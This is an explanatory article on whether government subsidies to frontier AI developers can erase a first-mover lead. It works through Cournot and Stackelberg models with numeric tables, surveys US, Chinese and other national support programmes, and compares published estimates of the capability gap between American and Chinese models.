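# Government subsidies to frontier AI developers and whether they erase a first-mover lead

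## What does it mean for a subsidy to erase a first-mover lead?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Training and running their models takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which governments now help to pay for. A subsidy is any public support that lowers a developer's costs or raises its revenue, such as cash, computing power, tax relief, a guarantee or a purchase of shares on favourable terms. Economists have studied how subsidies affect rival firms in different countries since the 1980s. Much of the theory that applies to AI developers comes from this work, which is known as strategic trade policy.

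Whether a government subsidy to a trailing developer erases its rival's lead depends partly on the size of the subsidy, but first on what "lead" means. The subsidy could eliminate the gap in capability, the extra profit the leader gained from being early, or the leader's power to act first and make the other developer adjust.

A lead, strictly speaking, is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in capability or in months. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into a single capability index. It reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 index points, or four months. A subsidy erases a lead in this sense if it lets the trailing developer build equally good models.

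First-mover advantage is the extra profit a firm earns because it acted before its rival, and a firm can have a lead without earning that profit. Lieberman (2026), in *First mover advantage*, defines the term as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early and takes that benefit to be economic profit, while noting that many studies look at market share or survival because those are easier to measure. Market share is a poor substitute for profit because the first firm in a market will have the bigger share at some point whether or not it succeeds. Lieberman and a co-author, Montgomery, urged researchers to use profits as well for this reason, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs* recounts.

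A first mover's power depends on commitment, which is a choice that the firm cannot later undo and that its rivals can see. For example, once a developer has paid for an enormous data centre, a rival must plan around it and may build a smaller one than it otherwise would have.

A developer can lose revenue to a cheaper competitor even while customers still consider its models better. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs other companies' routine work with AI agents, moved most of its needs to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, said he would simply use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

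A developer can also be close behind in capability but far behind in revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, yet China's six leading AI companies together have only about 10% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away. Revenue figures don't show who makes a profit. Still, a subsidy that closed the six-month gap would not by itself close the revenue gap.

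### Two firms without a subsidy

A small model makes the differences exact. Two firms sell the same product. The price equals a minus their total output, where a is a constant measuring the strength of demand, so each extra unit either firm sells lowers the price for both. Each unit costs either firm c to make, and a minus c is 12. *Export Subsidies and Timing of Decision-Making* (Hamada, 2006) uses this linear model for identical goods, and *Market Structure and the Demand for Free Trade* (Balboa, Daughety and Reinganum, 2001) uses a version in which the goods may differ.

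Call the outputs q₁ and q₂. Firm 1 earns 12 − q₁ − q₂ on each unit, so its profit is q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂). If it sells a little more, it earns the margin on the extra sales but loses a little on everything it was already selling. The gain and the loss balance when

q₁ = (12 − q₂) / 2.

This is firm 1's best response, the output that earns it the most given what the rival makes. Firm 2's best response has the same form. For every extra unit its rival makes, a firm does best by cutting its own output by half a unit. Because each firm does best by cutting back when its rival expands, their outputs are strategic substitutes, a term from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*.

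Now suppose both firms choose their output at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Economists call this simultaneous-move or Cournot competition. The outcome is stable only if each firm's output is a best response to the other's. The firms are alike, so both make the same amount q. Solving q = (12 − q)/2 gives q = 4. Total output is 8, the margin is 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 4 × 4 = 16.

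In leader-follower (Stackelberg) competition, firm 1 commits to its output q₁ first, and firm 2 sees it and responds. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will make (12 − q₁)/2, so it can work out its profit at each output it might choose.

| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Margin per unit | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
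| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The leader does best with 6. The follower makes 3, and the profits are 18 and 9.

The leader ends up with twice the follower's output and twice its profit, 18 compared with 9. Most of that gap comes from the follower's loss. In the simultaneous case each firm earns 16, so moving first gains the leader 2 and loses the follower 7. By the definition above, the first-mover advantage here is the leader's gain of 2, not the gap of 9 between the firms. A subsidy could therefore erase the advantage and still leave the leader well ahead of its rival.

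The bottom row of the table shows the same thing without a subsidy. A leader that commits to an output of 8 outsells its rival four to one and earns 16, the same as it would have earned if both firms had moved at the same time. Its lead in output is bigger than before, but it gains nothing from moving first.

Once governments step in, the right comparison is between the leader's profit and what the same firm would earn if it had not gone first, in the same market and with governments still free to pay subsidies. Using 16 as the benchmark can mislead, because public money for the rival will usually lower the leader's profit, and that fall alone does not show that going first has become worthless.

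A government measures success by the national payoff, which is the home firm's profit, subsidy included, minus the subsidy. Without a subsidy, the national payoff equals the firm's profit. If a government pays a subsidy of 5 and its firm's profit rises by 4, the firm is better off but the country has lost 1. As Neary and Leahy (2000) explain in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, this measure assumes that the firms sell everything abroad, so no home consumer gains from a lower price, and that raising a unit of public money costs the country exactly one unit.

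### Why the first move has to stick

The leader earns 18 only if it cannot go back on its output of 6. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would do best to cut its output to (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. A follower that expected this cut would make 3.75 instead of 3, the leader would then want to make 4.125, and the adjustments would continue until both firms were back at 4. The leader would therefore gain nothing by merely announcing an output of 6.

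The first-mover advantage also requires the rival to see the leader's move. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even slight noise in what the second firm observes eliminates the advantage. In the same example, if everyone expects the leader to make 6, a follower that gets a slightly odd signal will attribute it to noise and still make 3. The leader can then safely drop to 4.5, so expecting 6 was unsound, and the only consistent outcome is for both firms to make 4. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) similarly found that when the follower must pay a small cost to see the leader's action, payoffs are the same as if it could not see the action at all.

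These results, which would undermine the idea of a strategic first move with or without subsidies, probably overstate the problem in practice. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if each firm picks one action for certain. If firms may randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* had people play four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

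Still, the dispute matters for AI because rivals can see some of a developer's choices more easily than others. They can see a data centre being built, but it is much harder for them to see how much of its capacity goes to research, and the developer can change that share next month. Only building the data centre comes close to a commitment in the model's sense.

### What "output" stands for

In the model, each firm chooses a single number, which for AI developers represents the scale of AI services or capability they bring to market. The gap between 6 and 3 represents the capability gap. This is a rough fit because both firms in the model have the same costs and the same product, so the leader produces more only because it moves first. A real front-runner may also have better researchers, cheaper compute or an AI model that customers prefer.

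Developers also set prices, so a model in which they choose only output can give the wrong answer about whether leading is an advantage. Balboa and colleagues note that, without subsidies, firms that sell competing goods and choose prices would rather follow than lead, because a follower can see the leader's price and undercut it. Modelling developers as choosing output is reasonable when capacity is slow to build and hard to exceed, as with data centres, but less so when they have spare chips and compete on price. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, models two developers that choose capability first and price second. Sharing the market leaves each of them with less to gain from further capability, an effect that a model with only an output choice cannot show.

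The two-firm model also leaves out time. It has only one round, but a lead in months can exist only in a race that continues. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each developer divides its compute between serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize without guaranteeing it. The two-firm model combines these three uses of compute into one quantity, so it cannot represent a developer that serves fewer customers today in order to be further ahead next year.

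The actual market has more than two firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens of rivals in China. With so many rivals, a subsidy to one follower takes sales from the other followers as well as from the leader, so the two-firm numbers are likely to exaggerate the damage to the leader from any single subsidy.

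### What the answer depends on

The first question is which firm receives the subsidy. Subsidizing the leader and subsidizing the follower have different effects because the leader already takes its rival's response into account when it chooses its output, while the follower has no response to anticipate. If both firms are subsidized, each government has to determine whether its own national payoff has risen.

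The order of commitment also matters, and it involves governments as well as firms. Neary and Leahy observe that a firm may be able to commit to capacity or research before its government settles on a policy, and that firms may not believe a government's promises of future support. Hamada compares cases in which governments set their subsidies at the same time with cases in which one moves first. Balboa and colleagues let the firm with the chance to lead turn it down. In models with endogenous timing, players choose when to move, so the existence of a leader has to be explained rather than assumed.

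Whether a subsidy erases a lead also depends heavily on what the lead consists of. Lieberman lists four things that can sustain an early advantage: technology the firm can keep to itself, scarce resources it can secure first, customers who find it expensive or difficult to switch, and products that grow more useful as more people use them. Money helps a rival with some of these more than others. A rival can use it to buy chips, where they are for sale, but it does not directly persuade satisfied customers to switch. Part of a lead may also disappear without a subsidy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and from methods American developers have already proved.

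Finally, the model assumes that both firms want only profit. Some developers say they also want to avoid causing harm. A safety objective is the weight that a firm or government puts on avoiding harm, over and above profit. A leader with a safety objective may use its lead for testing as well as for income. If a subsidised rival shortens the lead by two months, a leader that seeks only profit loses some income, but one that planned to spend those months testing its next model must either skip the tests or let the rival go first.

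## Which subsidies do frontier AI developers get, and how large is the lead?

Governments support AI developers differently depending on whether their own companies are ahead. The United States, where the leading developers are based, mostly offers tax relief that any company buying servers can claim. China's state funds buy shares in particular developers, and some Chinese cities pay part of smaller developers' computing bills. Most of these subsidies are small compared with private investment. By most estimates published in 2026, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American ones.

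Not all of this support is a subsidy. A government that buys software at the market price, or shares at the price other investors pay, is acting as an ordinary customer or investor. Buying software or shares is a subsidy only to the extent that the government pays too much or asks for too little in return.

### The United States

The broadest support comes through the tax code. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. It also lets them deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately.

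The benefit is smaller than it sounds, because companies could always deduct the cost of servers eventually. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of them. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the deductions save it $2.1 billion in tax, whether it takes them at once or over several years. The ordinary schedule for computers allows 20% of the cost in the first year, 32% in the second and the rest over the following four. Discounted at 8% a year, the tax savings on that schedule are worth about $1.84 billion today. Taking the whole deduction at once therefore works like an interest-free loan from the government, worth about $0.26 billion to the company, or 2.6% of the price of the servers.

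Only a company that owes tax gets this benefit immediately. Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn large profits from other businesses and can use the whole deduction. A developer that is still losing money has to save it for later years, though it may pay less for compute if its cloud provider passes on some of the saving. The law therefore favours established companies over younger ones, regardless of which has the best model.

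Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the country, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. The exemption is a subsidy that every company building there can claim, and the companies that build the most receive the most.

Federal land is harder to classify, because whether it is a subsidy depends on the rent. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Private companies are to pay for the construction. They mainly gain time, since the department already owns the land and some of the sites have strong connections to the grid. The offer is open to all, but only companies that can raise billions of dollars can take it up, in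 practice the leading developers and the large cloud companies.

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The money pays for work, so it is a subsidy only if the department overpays. Because all four contracts had the same maximum value, they did little to change the order among the companies.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the federal government could backstop the financing of the company's data centres by guaranteeing its borrowing. She withdrew the word "backstop" within a day. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

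A loan guarantee is easy to overlook as a subsidy because it costs the government nothing up front. The lender charges less interest because taxpayers will bear the loss if the borrower fails. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year. The guarantee would also have helped one leader in particular, unlike the tax relief.

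A few days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a broader subsidy in a letter to the White House, asking it to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The 2025 tax law had raised that credit to 35%, so it would be worth up to $3.5 billion on the $10 billion purchase above, about 13 times as much as the faster deduction.

### A stake in OpenAI

*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a July 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, a transfer in the opposite direction to a subsidy. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Other American AI companies would hand over similar stakes, and a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund would hold them for the public. The deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the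 other companies supported it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary.

If OpenAI gives the shares away, it gets no money, so the stake is a transfer to the state. The national payoff doesn't change, because profit moves from shareholders to taxpayers in the same country. A 5% stake also wouldn't change what a profit-seeking firm does in the two-firm model. The output that maximizes a firm's profit also maximizes the remaining 95% of it, so the leader would still produce 6 and the follower 3.

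A free stake could still affect the lead. It would dilute existing shareholders and might make raising money slightly more expensive. It could also earn goodwill. Axios points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Ziady reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners at first. If ownership made officials more lenient, OpenAI would get a benefit that would not appear in any budget.

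The government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Unlike the OpenAI proposal, that deal gave the company money in return for the shares, $8.9 billion in total. Most of it came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Intel had expected to get the grant money without giving up shares, so the deal reduced its subsidy.

### China

After refusing outside investors for years, DeepSeek took its first outside money in 2026, and much of the interest came from the state. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company was seeking up to $7.35 billion and that its reported valuation had risen from $10 billion in mid-April to between $45 billion and $50 billion by 6 May. The Information reported in June that DeepSeek had closed a round of more than $7 billion. Fortune identified the state fund involved as the "Big Fund", which finances China's largest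 chipmakers, but The Wire China identified it as the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a newer fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, also has state shareholders. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) lists funds belonging to Beijing and Shanghai and a state-owned telecoms company among Moonshot's new investors.

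Some of the money in these investments is probably a subsidy, but nobody outside the deals can say how much. An investment is not strictly a subsidy if private investors paid the same price on the same terms. But a valuation that rises fourfold in three weeks suggests that the price depended heavily on who was bidding, and a state fund may accept a lower return than a private one would. DeepSeek and Moonshot are followers in the world market but leaders in China, so the same investment may help them catch up with OpenAI and make it harder for smaller Chinese developers to catch up with them.

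China has also promised much larger but less targeted sums. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes a national venture fund, announced in March 2025, that is meant to bring in $138 billion over about 20 years, including money from local governments and private investors. The fund is for advanced technology in general, not only AI.

City programmes come closest to the subsidy in the economic models, because they lower the price of each additional hour of compute. Beijing provides 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year. Shenzhen provides 500 million yuan (about $70 million) and covers up to half of a company's compute costs. These subsidies are valuable to a small start-up but almost irrelevant to a frontier developer. Before it switched to a MiniMax model, Polsia alone was spending $12 million a year on AI, nearly as much as Beijing's entire programme provides.

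The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in some Chinese provinces had begun cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount offsets part of the disadvantage of using them.

### Other countries

Most other governments with an AI programme have no frontier developer of their own. They pay for compute, which usually goes to followers far behind the leaders.

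| Place | Main support | Who benefits | Is it a subsidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A €20 billion fund, announced in February 2025, for "gigafactories": computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each | European developers and researchers | Yes, if users pay less than the full cost |
| Japan | A plan from November 2024 for ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030; a separate programme pays part of developers' compute costs | Chipmakers and domestic followers | Mostly |
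| South Korea | Computing power and data for five teams chosen in August 2025, with regular eliminations | A few domestic followers | Yes |
| India | About ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years from March 2024, including up to 40% off compute | Start-ups and researchers | Yes |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, announced in 2025, and about £1 billion for public computing | Start-ups and researchers | The computing is; the unit's investments may not be |
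| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | State-backed investment in developers and data centres, including a campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI | Mainly American leaders | Only if the terms beat those of private investors |

The Gulf states are unusual in financing foreign developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, which are at or near the frontier. If MGX pays more than the shares are worth, American developers gain and American taxpayers pay nothing, although some of the later profit goes abroad.

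South Korea's programme is the only one in the table that makes recipients compete to keep their support. That should favour the strongest followers, whereas a compute discount like India's spreads the money more widely.

### Public money next to private money

Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025. That total mainly counts investment in start-ups, so it omits much of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spend on their own data centres.

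DeepSeek's funding round, including private money, equals about 2.5% of that one year's investment. China's $138 billion venture fund comes to roughly $7 billion a year if the money arrives evenly, also about 2.5%, and AI will get only part of it. The EU's €20 billion is about 7%, but building the centres will take several years. The US Defense Department's four contracts would add up to less than 0.3% even if it spent them to their limits.

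American tax relief may well be the largest item on the list, though it attracts less attention than the stakes. It grows with private spending, so the companies already building the most collect most of it. At 2.6% of the purchase price, the relief on $100 billion of servers is worth $2.6 billion, more than three times the combined ceiling of the defence contracts. Public money therefore probably adds more dollars on the American side but matters more to each Chinese recipient. For a developer of DeepSeek's size, $7 billion could pay for years of salaries. DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

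### The lead among the top developers

The two-firm model has one leader, but at the end of 2026 the lead is changing hands among American companies. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places it and Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

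A model with a slightly higher score isn't always more capable. Epoch AI now estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another, and Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Individual developers' leads are also brief. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A developer whose first-mover advantage depends on having the single best model therefore has about three months to profit from it. If there is a lasting lead, American developers hold it as a group.

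### The lead over Chinese and open models

Comparisons between countries overlap with comparisons between closed and open models, because many Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. The overlap is incomplete, since Amazon has an open model, Ergo, and Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen 4 model closed.

Estimates of the gap differ in both method and result. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from an open model's score to the day a closed model first reached it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against earlier American models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, looked at the length of task that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles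 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives its November scores.

| Estimate | Period | Who trails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
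| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open models | About 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% (81.1 against 83.4) |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points (47 against 65) |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
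| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The 3% and 18-point gaps come from tests only weeks apart. They differ so much partly because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's best fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger, which is more noticeable than 3% but still modest. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on the new ones, which include a measure of how often a model makes things up. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which raised the top score.

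Measuring the lead in months avoids some of these problems but creates others. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka measured its lag at 64 days. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though the model had not changed. The measured lag grows until a better open model comes out, so it is larger just before a release than just after.

Raschka's figure also measures a past lead, the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the same index, and no open model has reached that score yet. A first mover's profit depends on how long its newest model will remain unmatched, which nobody can know until a rival matches it.

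The measured lead also depends on who chooses the tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi also ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in outside tests of front-end coding, which led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

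A week later, government testers reported a much wider gap in hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The most serious result is running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 never managed and the best models did 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

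The same model can therefore be at the front in web design and well behind in attacking networks. Estimates of the gap in hacking skills alone tend to be longer than Raschka's overall figure. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware presents a six-to-seven-month figure from Epoch AI as a gap in general intelligence, but Barry's figure applies only to cyber skills. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

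Estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's May evaluation showed it widening. The Decoder observed that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. The joint British and American results are harder to dismiss as political, but they cover only one kind of skill. As of late 2026, Chinese models seem to trail by three or four months on broad public tests and by six months or more on some of the hardest practical tasks.

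### What keeps the gap open

Compute is the most obvious cause. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China's own chips are much slower. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, and has half the memory.

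Chinese developers got around the controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in late 2026. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases as a result, and some data centres in the region now have idle chips.

The chip shortage limits what a Chinese subsidy can do, because a voucher that halves the price of compute does not add any chips. If developers already use every advanced chip they can get, vouchers for all of them mostly let chip owners charge more, and a voucher for one developer takes chips away from another. Subsidies for chip factories could eventually increase the supply, but that takes years. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that cheap power only helps to run less efficient chips and cannot make up for missing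 ones.

Staff are another constraint. Qian reports that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have fewer chips for researchers to experiment with. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A subsidy could raise salaries more easily than buy advanced chips, though the lack of chips would still deter some researchers.

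The true gap may also be larger than the public one because, as Raschka notes, American developers may have reached a given score with a private model well before they released a public one. The government sometimes causes the delay, as with the limits on GPT-5.6. Ziady reports that export controls also applied to Anthropic's most advanced models until the company negotiated their removal in mid-2026. When a leader holds back a finished model, followers appear to catch up on public indices even though the leader is no less capable. The leader earns less from customers in the meantime but can still use the model for its own research.

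### What narrows it

Once a developer has published a method or shown that something is possible, followers can learn from it without paying to repeat all of the failed experiments. Open models make this easier because followers can download, study and build on them. A Chinese subsidy to a developer of open models therefore also helps its competitors, including American ones.

Followers can also use distillation, which means sending many questions to a rival's stronger model and training their own model to produce similar answers. The answers are especially useful for the later stages of training, when a model learns to carry out particular tasks. Qian cites an estimate that these stages would take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, compared with 5% in early 2024. Distillation gives a follower some of the same results at a much lower cost, much like a subsidy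 funded by the leader.

It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American developers roughly halves their lag, but that includes all kinds of learning, much of it legitimate. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for that model's strength: Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) is very good at its work and has been developing the GLM series since 2021.

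Kimi K3's uneven results are weak evidence for copying. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason for the model's poor results on hacking tasks. If the American models refused to answer questions about hacking, their answers would have contained little about it for Kimi to learn from. But the same pattern would appear if Kimi's developer had prioritized coding over hacking.

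American developers are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware estimates that these defences and the tighter chip rules could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Mozilla's figures suggest instead that the lead is shrinking. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months on the closed trend is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling. Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month, so if both trends continued, they would catch up in around 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data stop at the start of September, before the release of Fable 5.2 and the latest restrictions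 on renting chips.

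## Can a subsidy give one of two equal firms a lead?

In theory, a subsidy can give one of two equal firms a lead. James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) that a government can put its firm in the position of a market leader if it commits to a subsidy before the two firms choose their output. The country gains even after paying for the subsidy, provided that the other government does not intervene and the firms compete on output rather than price.

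### One government pays

In the two-firm model without a subsidy, firms that choose output at the same time make 4 each. Suppose government 1 announces, before they choose, that it will pay its firm s for every unit. Firm 1 now earns 12 + s − q₁ − q₂ on each unit, and its best response becomes

q₁ = (12 + s − q₂) / 2.

Firm 2 gets no subsidy, so its best response is still (12 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

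q₁ = 4 + 2s/3 and q₂ = 4 − s/3.

Total output rises by s/3, so the margin, not counting the subsidy, falls to 4 − s/3. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm and cancels out of the national payoff. What remains is output times margin:

(4 + 2s/3) × (4 − s/3) = 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9.

This is largest at s = 3.

| Subsidy per unit | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Cost of subsidy | National payoff | Firm 2's profit |
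|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 49 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 64 | 48 | 16 | 4 |

The national payoffs equal the profits that an unsubsidised leader would earn by committing to outputs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. They match because setting the subsidy lets the government choose how much its firm will produce, knowing how firm 2 will respond, as a leader does. In the survey *Strategic Trade Policy*, Brander (1995) describes the government as converting its own first-mover advantage into one for its firm.

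At the best subsidy, firm 1's profit rises by 20 and taxpayers pay 18, so the country gains 2. It gains only because firm 2 produces less. If firm 2 stayed at 4, firm 1 would make 5.5 with the same subsidy, the margin would fall to 2.5, and the national payoff would be 13.75, which is less than with no subsidy.

Firm 2 cuts its output only if it believes the subsidy will last. Once firm 2 has settled on an output of 3, government 1 would gain by cancelling the subsidy before firm 1 produces, just as an unsubsidised leader would gain by cutting its output. If firm 2 expected the cancellation, it would keep its output at 4. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, likewise attribute a government's influence to its moving first, which changes what firms can credibly do. Tax relief written into law is probably a more credible commitment than a computing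 voucher that a city renews each year.

Sometimes a firm acts before the government sets the subsidy. Brander recounts an argument by Carmichael, who quoted a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank as saying that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided how much to subsidise the sale. A firm that expects a subsidy can then raise its price and rely on the government to offset the increase for the buyer. In Carmichael's model, each dollar added to the price brings a dollar of subsidy, and the country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme. An AI developer that signs data centre contracts before asking for public backing could put its government in a similar position.

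### Both governments pay

Government 2 can make the same calculation. If it pays s₂ per unit, government 1's best subsidy is 3 − s₂/4, slightly less than before because firm 1 now faces a subsidized rival. Government 2 follows the same rule, so both pay 2.4 when each responds optimally to the other, which matches the general formula in Hamada. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the margin before subsidy is 2.4, and each country's payoff is 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52. Neither firm has a lead, and each country's payoff is below the 16 it had without subsidies.

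The table shows the payoffs if each government can pay either nothing or 2.4. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Government 2 pays nothing | Government 2 pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 pays nothing | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Government 1 pays 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Government 1 is better off paying whether government 2 pays (11.52 versus 10.24) or not (17.92 versus 16). Government 2 faces the same choice, so both pay, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

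The firms, however, prefer subsidies, because each earns 23.04 when both governments pay them, compared with 16 when neither does. Balboa and colleagues also find that when firms with competing products choose output simultaneously, the firms prefer subsidies and their governments prefer free trade.

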